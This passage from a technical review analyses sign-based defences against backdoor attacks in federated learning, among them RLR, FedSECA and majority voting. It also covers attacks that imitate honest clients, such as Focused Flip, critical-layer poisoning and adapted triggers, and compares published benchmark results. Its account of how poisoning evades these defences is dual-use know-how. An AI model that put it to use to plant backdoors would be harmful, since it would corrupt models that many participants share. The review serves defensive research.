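Conversely, an attacker's update might disagree with the majority on just 1,000 of its 360,000 large entries, which would lower its score by less than 0.3 points. A check on the whole update would probably miss this, but majority voting or RLR could still block the attack if honest clients agreed with one another on those 1,000 coordinates.

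Neither rule has this protection on near-tied coordinates. Identifying the attackers would help there because the server could ignore all their votes, including those that look ordinary. In the earlier 33-client example, this would remove the advantage that let three malicious votes win 71% of such coordinates.

Xu and colleagues argue that signs become more informative as a model converges, because updates are then too small for an attacker to gain much by changing their size. But signal-to-noise measurements by Bernstein and colleagues showed that the signs of honest updates are noisiest late in training. Comparing whole updates can average out much of this noise, which a vote on one coordinate cannot do.

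### Weighting votes by agreement

Discarding a client because of its score is a drastic step, especially if the client is honest. FedSECA instead gives clients more or less weight in the vote. The server first compares every pair of clients and computes their sign concordance:

$$\omega(g_k, g_\ell) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{sgn}(g_k^j)\operatorname{sgn}(g_\ell^j)$$

Here $g_k$ is client $k$'s gradient and $d$ is the number of parameters. The result is 1 if two clients agree on every coordinate, 0 if they agree on half of them and −1 if they agree on none, provided that no entries are zero. A client's weight, called its concordance ratio, depends on how many clients it has a positive concordance with:

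$$\rho_k = \max\left[0,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\operatorname{sgn}\big(\omega(g_k,g_\ell)\big)\right]$$

If three honest clients mostly agree with each other, and two attackers mostly agree with each other but not with the honest clients, each honest client has a weight of $(3-2)/5 = 0.2$. The sum for each attacker is negative, so the attackers' votes get a weight of 0.

The server first limits the norm of each client's update and the size of each entry, and keeps only the largest 10% of each client's entries. After the weighted vote, it averages only the values whose sign won. This avoids the problem of RLR on FedAvg, where one value of −1 outweighed nine values of +0.01. Here the positive sign would win the vote, and the server would leave the −1 out of the average.

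Benjamin and colleagues tested FedSECA against seven attacks on convergence, but not against any backdoors. In the CIFAR-10 tests, two of the five clients were malicious and knew every honest client's gradient. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

The weights made the biggest difference against attackers who sent the average honest gradient, reversed and enlarged by about 30%. The model scored 0.82 with the weights but only 0.02 when every client had an equal vote. A simple calculation shows why two attackers can do so much damage. If each of the three honest clients sends the correct sign 70% of the time and both attackers always send the wrong one, the majority is correct only when all three honest clients are, which happens 34% of the time. Without the attackers' votes, the majority is correct 78% of the time.

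Against ALIE, the score was 0.72 with or without the weights. The attackers agreed with enough clients to get a high concordance ratio, while some honest clients got lower ratios, especially later in training. Removing small entries kept the model from collapsing. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a server that discarded clients based on this ratio alone could exclude honest ones and keep attackers.

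A backdoor attacker could probably keep its vote too. The formula uses only the sign of each concordance, so agreeing with another client on 51% of coordinates counts as much as agreeing on 99%. Clients that poison a small part of their data still train mostly on the main task, so their updates are likely to agree with honest ones on more than half of the coordinates. If every pair has a positive concordance, all clients have a weight of 1 and the election is an ordinary majority vote.

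Near-tied coordinates remain a problem. In the earlier example of a 17 to 16 split, FedSECA averages only the 17 winning values of +0.0001, if they are large enough to keep, and moves the parameter by the full +0.0001. FedAvg would barely move it.

### Learning which clients to trust

Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, also weight the votes, but they base the weights on each client's past record. They treat a client's sign as a message that noise or an attacker may have corrupted. If client $m$ sends the wrong sign with probability $p_m$, the best weight for its vote is

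$$w_m = \ln\frac{1-p_m}{p_m}$$

when errors are independent and both signs are equally likely beforehand. A client that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.4. Random votes have a weight of zero. For a client that is wrong 90% of the time the weight is −2.2, so the server reverses its vote and benefits from the attacker's information.

The server does not know the true signs, so it compares each client's votes with the result of the weighted vote. All clients start with equal weights. During an initial phase, the server counts each client's mismatches over all coordinates and gives the client a single weight. After that, it estimates a separate error rate for each client on each coordinate.

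In tests with 15 clients, Park and Lee found that up to seven could invert all their signs with almost no effect on accuracy. With nine attackers, training failed because the attackers usually won the vote and the server came to treat them as reliable. Random sign flips were harder to counter than complete inversion, since a random vote contains no information to recover. The main experiments also included attackers who sent random gradients, but none who planted a backdoor.

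The initial phase would do little against a backdoor attacker whose updates mostly resemble honest ones. If honest clients match the result on 60% of coordinates and malicious clients on 59%, their weights are 0.41 and 0.36. Three malicious clients would still have as much influence as about 2.7 honest ones.

Separate weights for each coordinate could even help the attacker. On a near-tied coordinate in the 33-client example, the three malicious clients win 71% of the votes when all weights are equal, so they appear to be right that often. Each honest client matches the result only 56% of the time. If the server estimated reliability from many such votes, it would give each malicious client about 3.5 times the weight of an honest one. The malicious clients would then win about 98% of the votes on that coordinate.

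This calculation does not come from Park and Lee. It leaves out the initial-phase estimate, which would slow the effect, and assumes that the same clients vote in every round. In the non-i.i.d. RLR experiment, the average client took part only about five times, which would be far too few votes to estimate its reliability on a single coordinate.

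## Attacks that remove the difference

Ozdayi and colleagues expected that if malicious clients imitated honest ones more closely, their backdoor would probably work less well. Papers from 2023 and 2024 tested RLR against three attacks that imitate honest clients. One changes a small set of weights that matter little to the main task, another confines the backdoor to a few layers of the network, and the third moves the whole malicious update closer to an honest one. Some attackers also adapt the trigger to the model, so that the model has to change less.

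All of these results concern RLR. Majority voting alone had already failed against clients that only poisoned their data, so an attacker has little reason to imitate honest clients when it is the only defence.

### Flipping weights that matter little

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) introduces an attack called Focused Flip. Each malicious client selects the weights that seem least important to the main task, about 1% in the layers that detect local patterns and 0.1% in the layers that combine them. It flips the signs of some of these weights so that the network reacts more strongly to the trigger. The client then trains as usual on clean and poisoned images, which links this reaction to the attacker's label.

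RLR counts the sign of each client's update, which can differ from the sign of the weight. If a client flips a weight from +0.30 to −0.30, the update is −0.60, so the client votes minus. An honest client that lowers the same weight from +0.30 to +0.29 also votes minus, and RLR counts the two votes equally.

The choice of weights probably helps the malicious clients vote with honest ones. By default, they prefer weights that the server's last step moved towards zero, so flipping such a weight moves it further in the same direction. Suppose that a weight has just fallen from +0.31 to +0.30 because most clients voted to lower it. If 16 honest clients still send −0.01 and four malicious clients send −0.60 to flip it, all 20 votes agree and RLR keeps the normal step. But the average is −0.128, almost thirteen times the honest clients' update. The malicious updates to this weight would then differ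 from the honest ones only in size, which RLR does not check.

Fang and Chen do not give this explanation, and it does not work for weights whose last step the server had reversed. But one of their comparisons supports it. They also tried flipping weights that were small and had barely changed, which makes the malicious values less conspicuous. Against RLR, this version took more rounds and reached a lower success rate.

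Their own explanation relies on the share of coordinates that RLR reversed during training. With Focused Flip, this share was close to its level under plain FedAvg, while an attack with a split trigger raised it considerably. This is weak evidence, because an attack that flips 1% of the weights could raise the share by only about one percentage point, even if the server reversed every one of them. The share does not show whether RLR reversed the weights the attacker had chosen.

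Fang and Chen tested the attack with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and moderately non-i.i.d. data (a Dirichlet parameter of 1). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They show the backdoor success rate under RLR only as curves, and conclude that the attack breaks the defence easily. RLR was reversing steps in these experiments, since even without an attack it lowered main-task accuracy from 71.7% to 65.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 33.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

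Fang and Chen also tested Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack that plants the backdoor in parameters that other clients barely change. These parameters are probably near-tied coordinates, where a few malicious votes can change the result. Yet Neurotoxin failed on Tiny-ImageNet under RLR. It also faded on that dataset under three defences that do not count signs, so RLR may have contributed little to the failure. The split-trigger attack also failed on Tiny-ImageNet, but in this set-up it failed even without a defence.

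### Poisoning only the layers that matter

A backdoor may depend on one part of a network much more than on the rest. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer network on clean data, trained a copy of it on poisoned data, and swapped layers between the two. Only one layer made a difference. Replacing it in the poisoned copy with the clean version lowered the backdoor success rate, and putting the poisoned version into the clean network introduced the backdoor there.

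Their attack confines the backdoor to the critical layers. For the other layers, the malicious clients send an average of models they trained on clean data. This limits the number of layers on which they differ from honest clients, but not necessarily the number of parameters. The critical layer in the example was fully connected, and such a layer often contains most of the parameters in a small image classifier.

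Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round, so on average one vote in ten was malicious. The data were non-i.i.d., and each figure is an average over five runs. VGG19 and ResNet-18 are much larger than the five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Network and data | Attack | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, RLR | Main-task accuracy, FedAvg | Main-task accuracy, RLR |
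|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary poisoning | 74.7% | 74.0% | 78.9% | 67.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Critical layers only | 83.6% | 89.2% | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary poisoning | 70.5% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Critical layers only | 89.1% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 73.4% |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary poisoning | 99.9% | 15.1% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
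| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | Critical layers only | 78.8% | 0% | 88.4% | 86.1% |

RLR did not stop even ordinary poisoning on the two large networks, so the layer attack's high success rates there do not show that imitation defeated the defence. Without any defence, the layer attack already beat ordinary poisoning by 9 percentage points on VGG19 and 19 on ResNet-18. Under RLR, its lead was 15 and 21 points, so at most a few points of its success came from getting past RLR.

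The failure against ordinary poisoning is surprising, because Ozdayi and colleagues had reduced the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 to 9.0% with the same malicious share. They used 40 voters per round, i.i.d. data and a threshold of 8, whereas Zhuang and colleagues used ten voters, non-i.i.d. data and larger networks. The experiments by Zhuang and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences.

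On the small network, RLR worked well against both attacks, and imitation weakened the backdoor, as Ozdayi and colleagues had predicted. Confining the backdoor to the critical layers lowered its success rate from 99.9% to 78.8% without a defence and from 15.1% to zero with RLR.

### Using the reversal to plant the backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues also designed a version of the attack for RLR. If the server will reverse its step on the critical layers, the malicious clients can send the opposite of the change they want, and the reversal will produce the change they want. Ozdayi and colleagues had tested a cruder form of this idea, in which malicious clients negated their whole loss function, and it had failed. Zhuang and colleagues' version reverses only the change to the critical layers.

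| Network and data | Backdoor success under RLR, normal update | Backdoor success under RLR, reversed update |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 66.1% |

Each version worked exactly where the other failed. On the small network, the server must have reversed most of the steps that the backdoor depended on, so an attacker who anticipated the reversal could exploit it. Main-task accuracy was 86.5%, slightly higher than with the normal update, so the server could not have detected the attack from ordinary test results.

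The earlier example of nine honest clients who vote at random and one malicious client shows why selective reversal can work. With a threshold of 4, RLR on FedAvg moved the model against the malicious client on about two thirds of the coordinates, provided its value was large enough to decide the average. If that client sends the opposite of what it wants, the model moves in the direction it wants on about two thirds of the coordinates. With RLR on majority voting, sending the opposite would slightly hurt the attack, because the model follows the malicious vote more often than it opposes it.

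Where honest clients agree, the server keeps its normal step and the reversed update backfires, as the negated loss did. The server may also have kept its normal step on VGG19 and ResNet-18, as Zhuang and colleagues conclude that RLR failed to reverse the relevant parameters in large models. The success rates fit two explanations. Malicious and honest clients may have voted alike on the critical layers. Or they may have voted differently, but with honest clients so united that the margin stayed above the threshold while a few large malicious values determined the average. Counting the votes on the critical layers would distinguish the two explanations, and limiting the size of each value would help only in the second case.

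### Copying an honest update

A malicious client usually has some clean data of its own, so it can train an honest model and use it as a template. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack called Chironex, which adds two penalties to the attacker's training objective. One grows with the distance between the malicious model and the template. The other discourages the model from relying on a few neurons that react mainly to the trigger, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons that each contribute a little. The trigger is a faint pattern across the picture that people are unlikely to notice.

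A malicious update that stays close to the template keeps the template's sign on some coordinates but not on others. If an honest update would be +0.010 on one coordinate and +0.001 on another, and the backdoor shifts both by −0.003, the malicious client sends +0.007 and −0.002, so its vote changes only on the second coordinate. This would preserve the vote where honest clients clearly favour one sign, which is where a disagreement would stand out. The remaining differences would mostly be on coordinates with small honest values, where honest signs are often close to random.

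The experiments had 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round for 200 rounds. A malicious client was therefore present in about 19 rounds, just under 10%. With i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data, the backdoor success rate was about 95.4% without a defence and over 93% under RLR. Qiao and colleagues describe main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 as slightly lower than with other attacks.

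The threshold reported with these figures cannot be right, so they are not clear evidence that the attack defeats RLR. The reported threshold is 40, but ten clients can produce a margin of at most 10, so a server that followed the RLR rule would have reversed every step.

The paper's explanation for the attack's success is also inconsistent with how RLR works. RLR reverses the learning rate when the sum of signs is below the threshold, but Qiao and colleagues say that the sums stayed below the threshold and that RLR therefore treated the malicious updates as harmless. If their code made this comparison backwards, a threshold of 40 would never have caused a reversal, and the "defended" server would have used plain FedAvg. The similar success rates with and without RLR are consistent with this.

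Other results in the paper are evidence against this. Qiao and colleagues also varied how unevenly they distributed the handwritten characters of FEMNIST among clients, by changing the probability $q$ that an example goes to the group of clients assigned to its class. As $q$ rose to 0.9, the backdoor success rate stayed above 90% under the other defences but fell steadily to about 75% under RLR. If the RLR server had been running plain FedAvg, its results should not have differed from the others in this way. Either way, the experiment does not show how well Chironex would work against RLR with a sensible threshold.

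With $q = 1$, the attack's success rate dropped further, by around 30%, under RLR and the coordinate-wise median. Qiao and colleagues say this is because attackers struggle to stay close to honest updates when clients hold very different data. But main-task accuracy also fell by more than 50%, so the two rules may simply have stopped the model from learning properly.

Chironex provides better evidence on whether imitation weakens an attack. When Qiao and colleagues gave the two penalties a very large weight, the malicious models came close to honest ones but the backdoor did not work well, as Ozdayi and colleagues had predicted. A moderate weight of 0.5 for each penalty made the attack stronger against FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction and discards outliers. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with both penalties, about 20% without the neuron penalty,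 and 0% without the distance penalty.

The prediction therefore holds only for very close imitation. An attacker must weaken its attack somewhat to resemble honest clients, but it gains more than it loses if the server would otherwise discard or reverse its update. The FLAME tests measured overall direction, so they do not show how large that gain would be under a rule that counts votes on each coordinate.

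Zhuang and colleagues also tested an older way of disguising the attack, which splits the trigger. Its backdoor success rate under RLR was 33.7% on VGG19 and 7.8% on ResNet-18, compared with 25.9% and 10.9% under FedAvg. The attack was so weak without a defence that these results provide little evidence about RLR. The corresponding entry for Fashion-MNIST is probably a copying error, because its three numbers also appear for a different defence on VGG19.

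### Adapting the trigger to the model

With a fixed trigger, such as a plus sign, the malicious clients have to change the model until it responds to that pattern. They can also change the pattern to suit the model. In the earlier model with two parameters, the backdoor worked once $y$ reached 3. If a better trigger makes the model respond three times as strongly, $y = 1$ may be enough. The malicious clients can then win fewer votes or send smaller values.

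Focused Flip combines this idea with its sign changes. Before each malicious update, the attacker adjusts a 3×3-pixel square (4×4 for Tiny-ImageNet) so that the network's first layer reacts to it as strongly as possible. Fang and Chen measured how much each part of the attack contributed against CRFL, the defence based on clipping and noise, rather than against RLR.

| Parts of the attack | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, Tiny-ImageNet |
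|---|---|---|
| Training on poisoned data | 87.0% | 50.8% |
| Training and sign flips | 88.9% | 71.4% |
| Training, sign flips and adapted trigger | 99.0% | 98.8% |

These figures are from round 50. On both datasets, the adapted trigger added more to the attack's success than the flips did. If the same is true under RLR, much of the attack's success there may have little to do with the signs of weights.

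An adapted trigger also makes the success rate harder to interpret. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture often make a neural network misclassify it, even when nobody has tampered with the network's training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, warn that an adapted trigger may push a picture across the boundary between two classes without creating a separate backdoor. In the extreme case, the trigger works at $y = 0$, and no rule for combining updates can prevent the attack because it needs no malicious updates. Researchers would have to test the adapted trigger on a model trained only by honest clients to find out how much of the success rate comes from malicious updates.

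The attack that Wang and colleagues propose tries to make the backdoor as independent of the main task as possible. The attacker searches for the trigger that most changes the model's output when added to a picture. Honest clients should then have little influence on the parameters the backdoor depends on. In one test, the malicious clients left after 400 rounds, and the backdoor success rate remained high for more than 1,000 more rounds of honest training. This would be expected if honest clients' updates did not strongly favour either direction for those parameters. Votes on those coordinates would then be nearly tied, so any defence based on voting would be weak there.

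Wang and colleagues tested their attack against six defences, but not against RLR or majority voting. The most similar defence they tested was the coordinate-wise median, which usually moves a parameter in the same direction as a majority vote would.

The median offered no protection. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 99.8% with it and 100% without a defence, and main-task accuracy was about 93% in both cases. In the same comparison, A3FL and IBA, two attacks from 2023 that also adapt their triggers, reached 100% and 99.9% under the median. Majority voting would probably have done no better, because it takes a full step even on a narrow majority, while the median is usually small when the signs are closely split. The result does not carry over to RLR, which would have reversed many of the steps decided by a narrow majority.

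### When the threshold may be to blame

Ozdayi and colleagues' prediction applies only if the server sets $\theta$ "appropriately". This makes it hard to refute, because a defender can blame any successful attack on a poor threshold. The published tests do not settle whether the prediction is correct, because Zhuang and colleagues and Fang and Chen do not state the threshold in the main text of their papers, and the threshold that Qiao and colleagues report is impossible.

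A good threshold is especially hard to find when few clients vote, because even a slightly stricter rule can reverse many more useful steps. Suppose that ten clients vote, none abstains and each sends the prevailing sign with a probability of 0.8. With $\theta = 4$, the server reverses about 12% of the steps on such coordinates. The margin of ten votes is always even, so the next stricter setting is $\theta = 6$, which reverses about 32%.

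Main-task accuracy can help show whether a threshold was too low. With too low a threshold, the server would have reversed few steps, and both accuracy and the backdoor success rate would have stayed close to their values under FedAvg. The ResNet-18 results of Zhuang and colleagues somewhat fit this pattern. With ordinary poisoning, RLR lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoor success rate by about ten, so a higher threshold might have stopped more of the attack.

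On VGG19, a low threshold is a much less likely explanation. RLR reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 67.3%, but the backdoor success rate hardly changed. The server was evidently reversing many steps, but not the ones that would have removed the backdoor. A higher threshold might have removed it, but only by reducing accuracy further.

Fang and Chen's results are closer to those for VGG19, since RLR lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points even without an attack. If all 20 of their clients voted, the range of thresholds that Ozdayi and colleagues recommend would be 5 to 16. But if malicious clients vote with the honest majority and differ only in the size of their values, as the selection of weights in Focused Flip suggests, their votes increase the majority's margin. A higher threshold would then reverse steps on which honest clients disagree before it reversed the steps that the attacker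 had enlarged. To defend against such an attack, the server would need to limit the size of individual values.

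## Independent comparisons

People who design an attack or a defence also choose the conditions in which they test it. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs many attacks and defences on the same code and data, which makes it the closest thing to an independent check on RLR. But it is not independent for every attack, because three of its authors, Dung Thuy Nguyen, Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong, also helped design IBA, one of the two attacks with adapted triggers in the comparison.

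### The same conditions for every defence

Dao and colleagues tested RLR on two image tasks, both with non-i.i.d. data. On CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients train a ResNet-18 in each round. On FEMNIST, 30 of 3,550 clients train a small network in each round to recognise handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. A tenth of all clients are malicious, and the server samples them at random like the others. A CIFAR-10 round therefore has one malicious participant on average and a FEMNIST round has three, but about a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds have none.

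Clients first train with FedAvg until the model has converged, and then train under the defence without attackers (for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10). The malicious clients attack during the next 300 rounds, poisoning 20 of every 64 images, and training continues for another 300 rounds after they stop.

The benchmark includes a fixed trigger, a split trigger and an edge-case attack, which uses rare or unusual pictures as triggers instead of adding a mark. A3FL optimises a small patch, and IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger. In a separate test, malicious clients take part in only one round and boost their updates. The table gives average backdoor success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

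| Attack | FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | RLR, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, FEMNIST | RLR, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 11.3% | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 23.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 2.8% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| IBA | 100% | 60.8% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Fixed trigger, one boosted round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.2% |

The edge-case results cover backdoors that need no added mark, which the paper introducing RLR did not test. On FEMNIST, RLR was the only one of eight aggregation rules that stopped this attack. Under the other seven, the attack's success rate was between 88.5% and 96.5%.

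Missing honest votes can help RLR, although they had looked like a weakness here. Suppose 27 honest clients send zeros on some coordinate because they have no pictures of the unusual kind, and three malicious clients vote plus. The margin is 3, so any threshold above 3 makes the server reverse the step. Under majority voting, the same three votes would set the direction of the step. Dao and colleagues give no results for majority voting.

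On CIFAR-10, success rates varied widely between rounds, which the averages don't show. Under RLR, each of the first five attacks reached 100% in at least one round, even the split trigger, which never exceeded 46.1% under FedAvg. The edge-case attack averaged 2.8%, so its success rate can have exceeded 50% in at most one of the 30 rounds averaged. Yet the benchmark lists a lifespan of 133 rounds, meaning that the rate was above 50% well after the attackers had left, so it probably jumped again later.

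One possible cause is that the reversed steps made the model unstable. An unstable model could give almost every picture the attacker's label in one round and none in another, so the success rate could swing between 100% and zero without a real backdoor. Accuracy figures from the same rounds would show whether this happened, but Dao and colleagues report accuracy only for training without attackers.

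The 0.0% success rate for the boosted attack calls for the same caution. If the server reverses a very large update on many coordinates, it moves the model far in the opposite direction, which could damage the main task as well as the backdoor. Norm clipping also reduced this attack's success rate to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, without that risk.

### Triggers that work before the attack

Dao and colleagues conclude that no robust aggregation rule reliably stops attacks with adapted triggers. IBA succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on both datasets against every rule except RLR. They call RLR the only exception in one passage but also name Krum in another. Against A3FL, Krum did better than RLR on CIFAR-10, limiting the attack's success rate to 31.9%, and limited it to 3.4% on FEMNIST.

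Their hypothesis is that RLR helps by weakening the model's association between the features such a trigger exploits and the attacker's label. The model already makes this association before the attack, and the malicious updates strengthen it. If the server reverses those updates, the trigger may become less effective than it was before the attack. This would resemble adversarial training, in which a model learns to classify manipulated pictures correctly.

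On FEMNIST, the A3FL result fits the hypothesis, but IBA still succeeded 73.9% of the time. IBA's generated trigger is not confined to a four-by-four-pixel patch, so it may exploit other features. The benchmark does not test the hypothesis directly. A direct test would train two models under RLR, one with attackers and one without, and then fit new triggers to both. If the hypothesis is right, the new triggers should work less well on the model trained with attackers.

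Dao and colleagues found that adapted triggers had success rates of up to 60% before the malicious clients had poisoned anything. Under RLR on CIFAR-10, A3FL reached 64.5% and IBA 60.8%. RLR may therefore have blocked most of what the malicious updates added, leaving the success that triggers have without poisoning, which no aggregation rule can prevent. The comparison is rough because they do not give a separate starting value for each attack or for a model trained with RLR.

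Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, leave IBA out of their main analysis for a related reason. They regard it as part backdoor and part adversarial example (an image altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with).

Errors in attack code can also inflate success rates. According to Dao and colleagues, the official A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less efficient once they corrected this. They also found that most attack code adds the trigger after preprocessing the image, whereas a real attacker would have to add it before. They warn that their own code may contain errors too.

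### The cost in accuracy

To measure how much each defence reduces accuracy, Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers. FedAvg reached 74.8% accuracy and RLR only 27.9%. Norm clipping reached 73.3%, Krum 68.2% and the coordinate-wise median 54.1%.

The dataset behind these figures is unclear. They appear under a heading for FEMNIST, but the table's caption doesn't specify a dataset, and two details point to CIFAR-10. FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the 74.0% that the ResNet-18 reached on CIFAR-10 before the attacks. FoolsGold's accuracy of 10.2% is about what random guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, while FEMNIST has 62.

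A model with 28% accuracy is useless on either dataset, however well it resists backdoors. The accuracy loss may have been smaller in the attack tests, which started from a model already trained with FedAvg. But if the 28% figure is for CIFAR-10, Krum offers a much better tradeoff there. It held the success rates of the fixed and split triggers to 5.1% and 1.8% while lowering accuracy by less than seven points.

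### A filter that looks at ten numbers

Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues also compared RLR with other defences in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, but one of those defences was their own. Their RLR results are useful mainly because they copied much of the original set-up, including the networks, triggers and thresholds.

Their defence inspects only the biases of the network's last layer. Each class has one bias, which raises or lowers that class's score for every picture. The server computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness of each client's bias changes and excludes clients whose values fall outside limits derived from the other clients' values. A likely reason this works is that relabelling dogs as horses gives a malicious client more pictures labelled as horses and fewer labelled as dogs, which shifts those two biases.

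The minimum and maximum distinguished malicious from honest clients well with i.i.d. data, but less clearly with non-i.i.d. data, probably because honest clients then also hold different numbers of each class. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to send ordinary values for these few biases, but Wilkerson and colleagues did not test this.

The following tests used ten clients with i.i.d. data, one of which was malicious. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy.

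| Rule | CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.0% / 79.5% | 43.2% / 85.1% | 100% / 93.4% |
| RLR | 3.6% / 54.1% | 8.0% / 57.5% | 0.0% / 92.5% |
| Bias filter | 8.3% / 73.7% | 12.4% / 77.9% | 0.7% / 92.2% |
| Bias filter and RLR | 7.3% / 74.2% | 8.3% / 78.2% | 1.8% / 91.9% |

RLR stopped the backdoor in all three tests. It lowered accuracy by less than one point on Fashion-MNIST, much as in the original experiment, but by more than 25 points on CIFAR-10. The combination was almost as effective against the backdoor, and its accuracy was about 20 points higher than that of RLR alone.

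As described, the combined method keeps only clients whose minimum exceeds the 75th percentile of all minimums, so at most three of ten clients can remain. Three votes cannot reach the listed threshold of 4, so RLR would reverse every step. Since the model learned well, Wilkerson and colleagues must have used a looser filter or a lower threshold for the combination.

Wilkerson and colleagues also report a test in which four of 40 clients split the trigger. With RLR, the backdoor success rate was 8.5% and accuracy was 71.8%, the same figures that Ozdayi and colleagues published for this test. The FedAvg figures differ from the original ones. Wilkerson and colleagues may have taken the RLR figures from the earlier paper, so this result should not count as a replication.

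### When a third of the clients are malicious

Wilkerson and colleagues tested RLR on non-i.i.d. handwritten digits, with 33 clients per round and $\theta = 7$. The backdoor success rate was 0.16% when 10% of clients were malicious and 99.89% when 30% were. This seems to contradict the results of Ozdayi and colleagues, whose rule had withstood malicious shares of up to 40%.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of threshold, $\theta$. Ozdayi and colleagues raised $\theta$ as the malicious share grew, while Wilkerson and colleagues list only one value for this dataset, $\theta = 7$. That is too low for ten malicious clients among 33, where the recommended range is 11 to 23.

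Suppose ten malicious clients all vote plus on a coordinate where the other 23 vote at random. The sum of the signs is $2X - 13$, where $X$ is the number of honest votes for plus. The sum reaches the threshold of 7 whenever $X$ is at least 10, which happens about 80% of the time, compared with 29% for three malicious clients. Raising $\theta$ to 13 reduces this probability to 34%, but a still higher threshold would make the server reverse even a unanimous honest vote if the attackers opposed it. The 30% test therefore shows that a fixed threshold fails when there are more attackers than the operator expected, but not that RLR must fail at this share.

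The bias filter also failed in this test, with an attack success rate of 98.7%, but combining it with RLR reduced the rate to 1.5%, with an accuracy of 93.2%. The filter may have removed enough malicious clients for the honest ones to outvote the rest under RLR. If so, the two defences complement each other, because the filter removes whole clients and RLR then works on individual coordinates.

### Ten voters or forty

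Results for CIFAR-10 can be compared across research groups because several used a fixed trigger and 10% malicious clients. In the last two columns, the first figure is for FedAvg and the second for RLR.

| Test | Clients per round | Data | $\theta$ | Backdoor success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | 40 | i.i.d. | 8 | 88.6% → 9.0% | 79.4% → 77.5% |
| Wilkerson and colleagues, AlexNet-style | 10 | i.i.d. | 4 | 91.0% → 3.6% | 79.5% → 54.1% |
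| Wilkerson and colleagues, ResNet-9 | 10 | i.i.d. | 4 | 43.2% → 8.0% | 85.1% → 57.5% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, VGG19 | 10 | non-i.i.d. | not stated | 74.7% → 74.0% | 78.9% → 67.3% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 10 | non-i.i.d. | not stated | 70.5% → 60.8% | 77.6% → 75.1% |
| Dao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 10 | non-i.i.d. | not stated | 58.2% → 11.3% | 74.8% → 27.9%, if CIFAR-10 |

RLR achieved both a low backdoor success rate and a small loss of accuracy only in the test with 40 voters. With ten voters, it either left the backdoor largely in place or ruined the model's ordinary performance.

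Sampling noise in the vote can account for part of this. If each client sends the prevailing sign with probability 0.7, the server reverses its step 34% of the time with ten voters and $\theta = 4$, 9% with 33 voters and $\theta = 7$, and 6% with 40 voters and $\theta = 8$. The smallest round has the most reversals because its threshold requires a larger majority and because close votes happen by chance more often with fewer voters.

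RLR lost little accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the same ten voters and the same threshold, so the number of voters does not fully explain the result on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a harder task, and honest clients may agree less often about how to improve a model that still makes many errors.

Non-i.i.d. data cannot fully explain why RLR failed in the tests by Zhuang and colleagues. Dao and colleagues also used non-i.i.d. data, ten voters and a ResNet-18, and RLR reduced the attack success rate to 11.3%. As noted earlier, Zhuang and colleagues may have used too low a threshold for their ResNet-18. For ten voters with one attacker, the lowest threshold that Ozdayi and colleagues recommend is 2. At that threshold the server reverses only exact ties, so their advice permits a setting with almost no protection.

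Studies disagree about split triggers partly because their attackers take part in different ways. When all 40 clients vote in every round, the parts of the trigger are always present together. Dao and colleagues sampled attackers at random and found that the split trigger was weaker than the fixed one, even under FedAvg. The split trigger became stronger when they let the attackers take part together, as in the original study of this attack.

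### Honest clients' training settings

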